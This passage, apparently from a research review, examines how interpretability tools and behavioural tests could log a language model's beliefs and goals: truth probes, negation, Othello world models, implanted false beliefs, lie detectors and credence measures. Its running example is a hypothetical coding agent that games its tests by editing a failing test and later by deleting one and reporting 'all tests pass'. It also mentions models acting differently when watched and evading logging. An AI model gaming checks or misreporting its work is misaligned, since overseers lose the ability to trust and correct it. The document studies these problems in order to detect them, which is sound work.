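The *bearer* is whoever has the attitude. "The test is out of date" might be the agent's own view, the view it ascribes to the user, or a line in a comment it is drafting for someone else. An overseer who mixed these up would correct the wrong party. A harder question is whether the bearer is the model or a character it plays. Beliefs about oneself need particular care, as *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) noted. If Karl doesn't know that he is Karl, he could think that he himself is a fool and that Karl isn't. Similarly, an agent that reads the records of its own earlier session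 might believe that some agent altered the test without believing "I altered the test". Only the first-person belief would give it a reason to confess or to hide what it did.

*Persistence across contexts* means how long a state lasts and in which situations it recurs. A developer might release the agent after watching it respect tests in twenty trials, then find that it respects them only when no deadline is close.

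The *origin* of a state shows how to correct it. Dennett observes that a false belief usually has a special history, much of which consists of true beliefs, such as the belief that a reliable person said so. The agent might think the test is out of date because of a misleading comment in the file, or because its training data contained many out-of-date tests. Deleting the comment would fix the error only in the first case.

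A complete account would have to list what the tools searched and what they couldn't interpret (its *coverage*). Without this, an overseer may take a log that lists no harmful goals as proof that the agent has none.

Finally, every entry needs a *test that could show it false*. "The agent wants to please the user" could explain why an agent edits the test (the user wants the release) or why it refuses (the user wants sound software). An entry that fits whatever the agent does gives the overseer false confidence, because the overseer can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

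### A sample log

Suppose the agent leaves the program unchanged and edits the test to expect $100. Part of an ideal log might look like this. The entries are invented, and the right-hand column gives a rough estimate of what interpretability tools could supply in late 2026.

| Entry | Could current tools fill it in? |
|---|---|
| Judgement, credence 0.99: the discount test fails. Origin: the test report. | Largely. Researchers know the proposition in advance and can check it, so they could train a probe for it. |
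| Judgement, credence 0.9: the program is wrong and the test is right. Origin: reading the code. | Partly. A probe could give a score, but a score is not automatically a credence, and somebody has to think of the question first. |
| Supposition: if the test expected $100, it would pass. | The content, perhaps. No tool reliably distinguishes supposing from believing. |
| Goal: every test passes. Outweighs: customers get the right discount. | Only as a hypothesis, which experiments could support. |
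| Reasons: the supposition and the goal led to the edit, and the judgement that the program is wrong did not prevent it. | Partly, for a single output. Not for the task as a whole. |
| Action: change the expected price from $90 to $100. | Yes. Ordinary software records it. |
| Standing goal: get work approved, whether or not it is right. Bearer: the agent itself. Persistence: tasks with automatic checks. | Not from the weights alone. Researchers would have to find situations that bring the goal out. |
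| Coverage: internal states that the tools could not interpret. | Partly. Researchers can measure how much they failed to reconstruct, but not what it meant. |

Current tools are best at filling in the entries for the failing test and the edit, which an overseer needs least because both are visible anyway. The entry for the standing goal matters most. To test that entry, developers could run the agent on many similar tasks and tell it in half of them that a person will check every price by hand. If the agent repairs the program equally often in both halves, the entry is probably wrong, at least about tasks like these.

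### What makes a state about one thing and not another

To put "the discount test fails" in the log, a researcher has to match that sentence to a pattern of numbers. Theories of mental content, known as psychosemantics, try to explain when such a match is correct. Most rely on information, use, or both, two principles that Chalmers distinguishes.

Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. For example, some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge at a certain angle comes into view, so they represent edges at that angle. Theories differ on which conditions count. In some, they are the conditions of the environment in which the system evolved or learned, and in others, those of its present environment. Researchers apply this principle when they label a feature by the texts that activate it.

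A state often correlates with several things it might represent. If developers approved the agent's work in training whenever the tests passed, a state that tracked passing tests also tracked approval. Error is also hard to explain in terms of information. Suppose a state is active both when tests fail and when a test report is garbled. If it represents whatever activates it, it represents "a failing test or a garbled report" and can never be wrong. Chalmers thinks the information principle works fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy.

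Under the use principle, the content of a state depends on the later processing and behaviour it drives. Chalmers discusses a well-known method that relies almost entirely on use. Researchers studied how the model GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted its activations for "The Eiffel Tower", then restored the originals at particular layers to find which layers brought "Paris" back. By editing an important middle layer, they could make the model place the tower in Rome and even advise people to fly there to see it. But when they gave the edited model "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. The researchers may have changed a belief about where the tower is, or something closer to a habit of following one name with another. The effects fit both descriptions to some extent.

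Dennett uses a thermostat to show that the way a system uses its states may do little to settle what they are about. The device's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about its internal workings makes its states about temperature. Fewer interpretations fit as the device gains an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear that hears complaints, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Similarly, a coding agent that can open files, run programs and read the results is easier to interpret than a network that only continues text.

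An account therefore works better when it combines information and use. When Anthropic swapped Texas features for California ones, it relied on both what activated the features and how they affected the answer. Chalmers favours a theory that explains perception mostly through something like information and thought mostly through use.

An interpreter must also decide which runs of a model to consult. Lewis describes a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state means that register 17 holds a certain number. In one defective unit, that state no longer plays its normal role, but Lewis argues that it still means the same thing because the interpretation applies to the whole kind of calculator. He also argues that the best interpretation of a person, Karl, is the one that works best for Karl's kind. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they use thousands of prompts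 to label a feature and then apply the label to one conversation. But if developers have since retrained the model, it may be unclear whether the new version belongs to the same kind, and the old labels may be misleading.

### Endless beliefs and outside facts

One objection to a complete log is that it would never end. Anyone who believes that the test fails arguably also believes that the test fails or the moon is made of cheese, and the same holds for any other proposition after "or". Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active, the most significant ones, or those that match an overseer's query. Dennett also sees no practical problem, because an interpreter needs only the implications that matter to what the system is about to do.

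These replies work, but the log should distinguish what a model has stored from what it could work out. The agent might have stored that the release is on Friday and that Friday is a public holiday without combining the two facts. If the log listed "nobody will be in the office to check the release" as a belief, an overseer would expect the agent to act on it, but the agent may not do so until something prompts it to draw the conclusion.

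Another objection is that content may depend on facts outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical makeup. A person there could be internally identical to someone on Earth and still have beliefs about a different substance. Chalmers offers three ways to handle this: use facts about the environment in the interpretation, log only "narrow" content, which depends on internal states alone, or use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". Lewis thought narrow content was the right kind for explaining behaviour.

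An overseer would want to know both kinds of content. Suppose the coding agent believes the database it is connected to is a disposable copy. Its internal state could be the same whether the database is a copy or the shop's real customer records. The overseer could predict from the narrow content that the agent will feel free to erase the data, but would need the facts about the connection to know whose data it would erase.

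### Whether "belief" and "desire" are the right categories

Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude categories from everyday psychology. These categories might fit language models even less well than they fit people. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to engineer better ones, but expects these to include something close to goals and models of the world. He also concedes that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict a system's behaviour better than one in terms of beliefs and desires. But the algorithmic explanation may be too complicated for people to follow, and it would leave out the system's reasons and the patterns that different algorithms share.

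The format of a log can also mislead, because it forces attitudes into sentences. Dennett imagines a diner who orders baked beans and has to answer "How many?" People's wishes are rarely that exact until they have to put them into words, and the same is true of many of their convictions. A model's states may be vaguer than any English sentence, or more like a map than a sentence. A good log would therefore give a range where the evidence supports only a range. It could also add new attitude types when they improve predictions, since the checklist doesn't depend on the words "belief" and "desire".

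### The case for studying behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a more practical objection in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Researchers typically list the features of a belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and then look for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede argue that this method can't rule out rival explanations unless researchers also observe the model's behaviour across many contexts.

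Their main example is acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose at hand without necessarily believing it. A lawyer, for instance, can accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent. Acceptances guide action and have to be fairly coherent, so a probe meant to detect beliefs could easily detect acceptances instead. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay fixed across contexts, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes.

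Friedman and Duede also discuss the rhyming experiment, in which the candidate word that Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't use could still influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this influence as a sign that the model lacked the commitment typical of an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan in mind and let it shape how they carry out their main plan. On this view, the circuit alone can't show whether the model was uncommitted or sensibly flexible.

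There is a precedent in neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another, and scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. After observing how the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

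For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training and system instructions, the prompts, the available tools and the conversation so far. They cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025) as a success for this approach. In one example, the researchers asked models whether to ban single-use plastics, then checked whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about such questions, both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly. Friedman and Duede also call for "severe" tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

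This is a strong argument for two items on the checklist, persistence across contexts and a test that could show the entry false. It is a weaker argument for putting behaviour ahead of internals, because acceptance is also hard to identify from behaviour. In the discount example, an agent with credence 0.95 would edit the test, but it would stop if the loss from editing a sound test were 99 instead of 9, because the threshold would rise to 0.99. An observer might conclude that the agent had merely accepted that the test was out of date, when it had believed this all along and had only become more careful. An internal measure of credence that held steady as the stakes changed would help distinguish belief from acceptance.

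Friedman and Duede admit that good behaviour in one context doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, and that models may behave differently when they detect observation. Internal evidence is most useful for these problems. If the same mechanism produces an agent's honesty in a test and in real work, there is some reason to expect the honesty to carry over. The electric fish research also supports a combined approach, because the scientists learned from behaviour what to look for and then found the mechanism by looking inside. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, but expect them to play a smaller part in the account.

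### How complete an account could be

A log of everything a model believes and wants is only an ideal, because the model may have infinitely many beliefs and nobody has a full theory of mental content. Chalmers adds that some facts about what a program will do are impossible to compute, and that a sophisticated AI system could find ways to evade logging.

In some cases, there may also be no definite belief or goal to record. Lewis accepted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He refused to believe that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly, and said that a proof that they could would only show that some principle was still missing. Dennett accepts more readily that such ties are possible in principle, but thinks that radically different interpretations of a human being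 hardly ever work equally well in practice. Nobody knows yet whether ties are as rare for language models as for people.

When the best interpretations tie, Lewis suggests either keeping only what they agree on or, more daringly, ascribing everything that any of them contains. An overseer who kept only what they agree on could miss a dangerous goal that half of the evidence supports, and one who ascribed everything could end up with a log full of contradictions. It would be safer to list the rival interpretations and state what would decide between them.

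A partial account can be sufficient if it answers a specific question. For example, a developer deciding whether to let a coding agent work unsupervised needs to know whether it will weaken tests to make them pass. The account must then include the beliefs and goals that affect this choice, and measure their strengths accurately enough to predict it in the situations the agent will meet. It should predict the agent's behaviour in new situations better than past behaviour alone does, and changing the states identified in the account should change the agent's choices in the expected way. How often the account may be wrong depends on what the agent can damage. A hospital that lets an agent update the software on its infusion pumps needs a more accurate account than a software company that reviews every change before release, which could accept a fairly rough one.

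## Finding beliefs with probes

If a language model has an internal record of which statements are true, that record is an obvious place to look for its beliefs. Researchers look for this record with truth probes, whose only input is the model's activations for a sentence.

### How a truth probe works

Researchers usually begin with short sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used sentences about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", together with false ones. The model reads each sentence, and the researchers record its residual stream at one layer, normally at the final full stop, because attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence by then. Each activation $h$ gets a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The probe computes

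$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. If the probe also works on sentences that the researchers held back, $w$ is a candidate for a *truth direction*. A common measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0.

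To find out whether the model uses this direction, researchers steer along $w$ by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ and letting the model finish its computation. This always changes the probe's output, since $w \cdot h$ changes by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$, so researchers check whether the model's output changes too. If $\alpha$ is negative, a model that uses this direction should become more likely to call a true sentence false, and it should give worse advice. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model might recommend the newspaper.

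### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief. *Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects the model ought to know about, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. *Coherence* requires the beliefs to be roughly consistent, to survive rewording, and to extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". *Uniformity* requires one method of decoding to work across subjects, partly because researchers most want to read a model's beliefs on questions where they don't know the answer and can't train a new probe. *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief when it chooses its output.

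None of these is enough alone. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled, unambiguous facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence has the same weakness, because statements that are true in an imaginary world are also consistent with one another.

### The failure on negated sentences

Early probes classified simple sentences accurately but gave incoherent answers when the sentences were negated. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false. The networks did impressively well, but the data contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added the word "not" to such sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some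 training on other negated sentences. A method by Burns and colleagues that searched for coherent answers without using labels also proved fragile.

Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, found better evidence that large models represent truth as directions in activation space. They introduced a simple probe whose direction is the average activation for true sentences minus the average for false ones. By shifting activations along such directions, they could change whether a model treated a statement as true. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences about one topic also worked on other topics, though one trained only on affirmative sentences still failed on negations.

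Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. In their account, the activation for a sentence is approximately

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau \pi\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true sentence and $-1$ for a false one, and $\pi$ is $+1$ for an affirmative sentence and $-1$ for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in every case. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

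Suppose that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.2. In affirmative sentences the two always vary together, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns their sum, $t_G + t_P$. The scores in the table are computed after subtracting the topic average and without the constant $b$, so a positive score means "true".

| Sentence | Activation | Score along $t_G + t_P$ | Score along $t_G$ alone |
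|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | $t_G + t_P$ | 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy. (false) | $-t_G - t_P$ | −1 − 1.44 = −2.44 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Italy. (true) | $t_G - t_P$ | 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | $-t_G + t_P$ | −1 + 1.44 = 0.44 | −1 |

The probe classifies all of its training data correctly but gets every negated sentence wrong. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets researchers separate the two directions and keep only $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues built a detector this way that classified simple statements with 94% accuracy, and $t_G$ also worked on sentences joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data.

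Bürger and colleagues studied a single layer of each model, but results can differ between layers. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. From layer 4, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was nearly perfect on similar ones, but up to layer 10 its AUROC on the negated versions was about 0. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one about 10%. By layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, the two were about equal, and in later layers the general direction dominated. In the worked example, this is like shrinking $t_P$ from 1.2 to 0.5. The same faulty probe would then give the true negated sentence a score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and classify it correctly. So the two-direction picture seems to describe a stage in the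 computation before the model has finished combining the fact with the "not".

For simple facts, probes at suitable layers do fairly well on both accuracy and coherence. They do worse when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues also tested equations with up to three operations, and sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes could detect truth only in later layers, and those trained on plain facts didn't work reliably on these statements. Some of these failures may occur because the model has no belief for the probe to find. For example, a model that hasn't calculated (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) has no belief about whether the answer is 13.

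### The Othello board and the test of use

The clearest evidence that a model can use what a probe finds comes from a model trained on the board game Othello. Players capture a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, which flips the captured discs to their color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves, and it learned to continue games with legal moves. Non-linear probes did well at reading the state of each square from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. Changing the activations also changed the model's moves.

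Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was about 75% accurate, compared with 62% for always guessing the square's most likely state. A probe that classified each square as *mine*, *yours* or empty, relative to the player about to move, was 99.6% accurate.

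The reason is much the same as with negation. The colour of a disc is the product $m \cdot s$, where $m$ is $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and $s$ is $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. A product of $+1$ means black. The direction for "mine" points towards black on half of the moves and towards white on the other half, so over many positions a linear probe cannot use it to find the colour. The probe could still learn which squares are empty, which is presumably how it did better than guessing. A non-linear probe can multiply $m$ by $s$, so it recovered the colours. Storing $m$ is useful to the model because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

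Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this representation of the board to choose moves. They added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector for a square to the residual stream, and compared the model's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, the model made an average of 2.7 errors per position. With it, the average was 0.10 when they flipped a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc. A representation of the board that controls the moves this precisely is a good candidate for a set of beliefs, though a very narrow set.

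From about the middle of the game, the model often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board became readable, so it may also use shortcuts that don't require the complete board. A model can also encode the board without using it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model that played legal moves about 95% of the time. Its activations encoded the board linearly, but its choices did not depend on that encoding. A four-layer model did use its encoding of the board.

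Friedman and Duede point out that the Othello result is also a warning for truth probes. Researchers choose which concept to probe for, and two reasonable ways of describing the same board gave very different results. A language model might sort statements by some property that overlaps with truth and that nobody has thought to test.

### Whether one truth direction works everywhere

Some evidence supports uniformity. Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that truth probes generalise well across logical transformations of a sentence, though less well to broad question-answering tests. In the most thorough study, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared statements that are true by definition, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and descriptions of ethical behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained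 on any one of these worked well on the others.

This is impressive, but the transfer to fiction is a reason for caution. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in this dataset. If a probe for empirical facts also scores it as true, then the probe doesn't separate what the model believes about the world from what it treats as correct within a story. An overseer who read every high score as a belief about the world would conclude that the model believes Frodo was a real person.

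The same probes did little better than chance on *sycophantic lying*, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user had claimed relevant expertise and proposed an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. These may not all have been lies, since a person might sensibly change their mind when an expert disagrees. However, a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including the sycophantic answers. The researchers conclude that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. Chat training seems to make probes generalize less well to sycophantic lies. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the untuned version of the 70B model, but only 0.62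 in the chat version.

A general direction would satisfy uniformity, but Ying and colleagues found that it fails the test of use. They steered Llama 3.1 8B while it answered factual questions. On average, directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5%, whereas the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones, and that only these influence the output. Both effects are small, and the general direction also included variation due to sycophancy, so the test may not have been fair. No single direction has yet done well on both uniformity and use.

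### What else a truth probe may detect

Other properties that coincide with truth are harder to remove than a missing "not". True sentences are often also widely believed, accepted by experts or likely to appear in text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) presents datasets that separate truth from another property. In one, the prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a false answer is the more likely continuation. In another, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A further dataset separates truth from what a character in the prompt privately believes.

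The researchers ran eight earlier probes on three open models, the newest of which was Google's Gemma 4 31B, and every probe failed at least one of three tests. Many were largely detecting how likely a response was, or whether it followed instructions. A new probe passed all three tests. It is also linear, but its training data included elementary facts with answers that conflict with the instructions. Probes can evidently improve when researchers know which confusion to remove, but nobody has a complete list of the possible confusions.

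Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and they discard every question on which this belief is wrong. That is sensible for testing lie detectors, but it means that belief and truth never differ in the data, so the tests can't show whether a probe tracks what the model believes or what is true. Nearly all work on truth probes shares this limit, and overcoming it requires cases in which the model is mistaken.

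A truth probe may also respond to claims that the model accepts only for the task at hand. Friedman and Duede think that designing a dataset to separate these claims from beliefs would be a research project in itself. The dataset would have to vary the practical stakes while holding the evidence fixed, and vary the evidence while holding the stakes fixed. They add that a model's beliefs could be fragmented, with different beliefs active in different contexts. A probe trained on sentences in a single setting would miss this.

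### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can give a model false beliefs on purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights that store a fact, and *synthetic document finetuning*. In the last method, another model writes tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim for granted, and the researchers train the target model on them.

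They tested in three ways how deeply the model held each claim. To test generality, they gave it tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they applied truth probes to the model's activations.

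Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false claims in their tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents used the claims, defended them and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Giving a reasoning model up to 1,200 tokens to think critically made almost no difference.

The plausibility of a claim mattered a great deal. Models trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used this rule in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A log that recorded either law as the model's settled belief would be misleading.

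A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, both in the models trained on documents and in those that were only prompted. So the probe gave similar readings for claims the model would defend and claims it would soon drop. The prompted claims look like acceptances, but a believer might also drop a claim on hearing that it was false. Varying the practical stakes would have been a better test, but Slocum and colleagues didn't do this.

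They also tested whether *any* linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, then trained a probe on these and other facts to find one direction that separated true from false, including on a topic left out of the probe's training. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that date. The claims it missed had become linearly indistinguishable from the model's genuine knowledge.

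The claims that the probe caught are harder to interpret. The model may have disbelieved them at some level, or the probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents. The probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

An overseer also has to deal with a model that believes one thing and says another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to do this and checked their beliefs by reading their chains of thought. According to a summary of the study, most earlier models built for this purpose showed no clear evidence of holding the belief their makers assumed. Across 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters, lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. On the 13 trained models, every detector based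 on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with 82% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), and it had an advantage because Cooney had used chains of thought to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

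Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, a coding agent that deletes the only failing test and then reports "all tests pass" misleads the user with a true statement.

### Measuring credence

A truth probe outputs a number between 0 and 1. This number is not necessarily the model's credence, because the probe is trained on labels that record whether sentences are true, not how confident the model is. If researchers calibrate a probe well, about 80% of the sentences it scores at 0.8 will be true. The model could still be certain that all of them are true and be wrong about a fifth.

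An agent's credences should at least be consistent with one another. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, and treats these as fair prices for bets that pay $1. It will buy both bets for $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. This is a simple case of the Dutch book argument, that credences which break the rules of probability expose an agent to a guaranteed loss. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the argument to language models' confidence reports. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) turns a related theorem by Bruno de Finetti into a test that checks a model's probabilities only against one another, so it needs no correct answers. The paper recommends testing within one role at a time, since a model's probabilities needn't match when it plays two different forecasters.

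Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) applied a similar check to probes in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Their probes classify each statement as true, false or neither, where "neither" counts as suspended belief. To estimate the probability of a claim $P$ given another claim $x$, they probe the sentence "Given $x$, $P$". Across 12 open models, the probabilities were rarely perfectly coherent, but making them coherent typically required a small correction, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

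They then measured how well each belief holds up alongside the rest of what the model takes seriously:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of other claims } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of other claims the model does not disbelieve}}$$

where both counts cover only claims that the model believes or suspends judgement on, and $t$ is the lowest probability among the statements that the probe counts as beliefs. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the second belief more fragile. Beliefs about where cities are had a typical stability of 0.88, against 0.71 for which medicines treat which conditions. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more, on average, when a user repeatedly challenged them, in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This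 gives the measure some predictive value beyond the raw score. The bar for belief is low, though. With three options, a claim can count as believed at a probability only just above one third.

Behaviour offers another route to credence. Herrmann and Levinstein thought it unpromising in 2024, partly because a model can't collect its winnings from a bet and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give some reason to be more optimistic. They asked models 16 kinds of question about each of 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The researchers assumed that a single number $z$, the model's degree of belief, lay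 behind all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$,

$$\text{logit} \Pr(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\, \text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(z) = \ln \frac{z}{1 - z}$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set the threshold for saying yes and how sharply the model switches there. They estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. The probabilities that capable models stated in words turned out to be fairly good measurements of $z$, which is convenient, because anyone can ask for them.

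Models are less coherent when they respond to new evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models became less confident when given irrelevant evidence, which should not have changed their confidence, and responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. The paper tested earlier models, and newer, more capable ones may do better.

Smolin and Wilder's method can't detect a model that lies consistently, because its answers would also fit a single number. But researchers could use the method to check a probe. If the probe's score matched $z$ on questions where a model has no reason to lie, and kept matching as the stakes changed, they would have better grounds for treating the score as a credence on questions where the model has a reason to lie.

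## Inferring goals

Researchers can train a truth probe because they can label statements such as "Paris is in France" as true or false. They have no comparable labels for a language model's goals. They could label an agent's activations with the goal stated in its instructions, but the resulting probe might detect only which instructions the agent had read. Most attempts to find goals therefore start from behaviour, which depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its goals.

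### Two goals behind one edit

Suppose a coding agent edits a failing test instead of fixing the program. Its goal may be to make the tests pass or to satisfy the user. The table shows the agent's estimates of how likely each action is to achieve each goal, before and after it learns that the user would object to an edited test.

| Goal | Chance of success by editing the test | Chance of success by fixing the program | Predicted action |
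|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | 0.95 | 0.6 | Edit |
| The user is satisfied | 0.7 | 0.6 | Edit |
| The tests pass (user would object) | 0.95 | 0.6 | Edit |
| The user is satisfied (user would object) | 0.1 | 0.6 | Fix |

Both goals predict the original edit, so the edit alone can't show which one the agent has. A supervisor could test this by telling the agent about the objection. Only an agent that wants to satisfy the user should then switch to fixing the program.

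This test works only if the agent believes the message. If its credence in the message is $q$, its estimated chance of satisfying the user by editing is

$$0.1q + 0.7(1 - q) = 0.7 - 0.6q$$

which is below 0.6 only if $q$ is greater than 1/6. An agent that wants to satisfy the user but has credence 0.1 in the message puts this chance at 0.64. It keeps editing, and the supervisor wrongly concludes that it cares only about the tests. The opposite mistake is possible too. An agent that cares only about the tests might infer that an unhappy user will undo the edit, and fix the program for that reason. The supervisor needs separate evidence of what the agent believed after reading the message, perhaps from a probe or from other choices that depend on the same belief.

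### Why behaviour alone fits any goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what someone wants from what they do, usually by assuming that they act almost optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), writing about people, proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem has no general solution without that assumption.

One way to model a person is as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ assigns each result a number for how much the person wants it, and the planner $p$ turns those wants into a policy $\pi$, which gives an action for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer who knows the policy has to find a pair for which $p(R) = \pi$.

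For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner maps $R$ to $\pi$, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$. If a planner and reward function $(p, R)$ fit the behaviour, so do $(-p, -R)$, which reverse both what the agent wants and how it acts on those wants. The coding agent could be a competent agent that wants the tests to pass, or a perfectly incompetent one that wants them to fail and always picks the worst way to achieve that. Watching it for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

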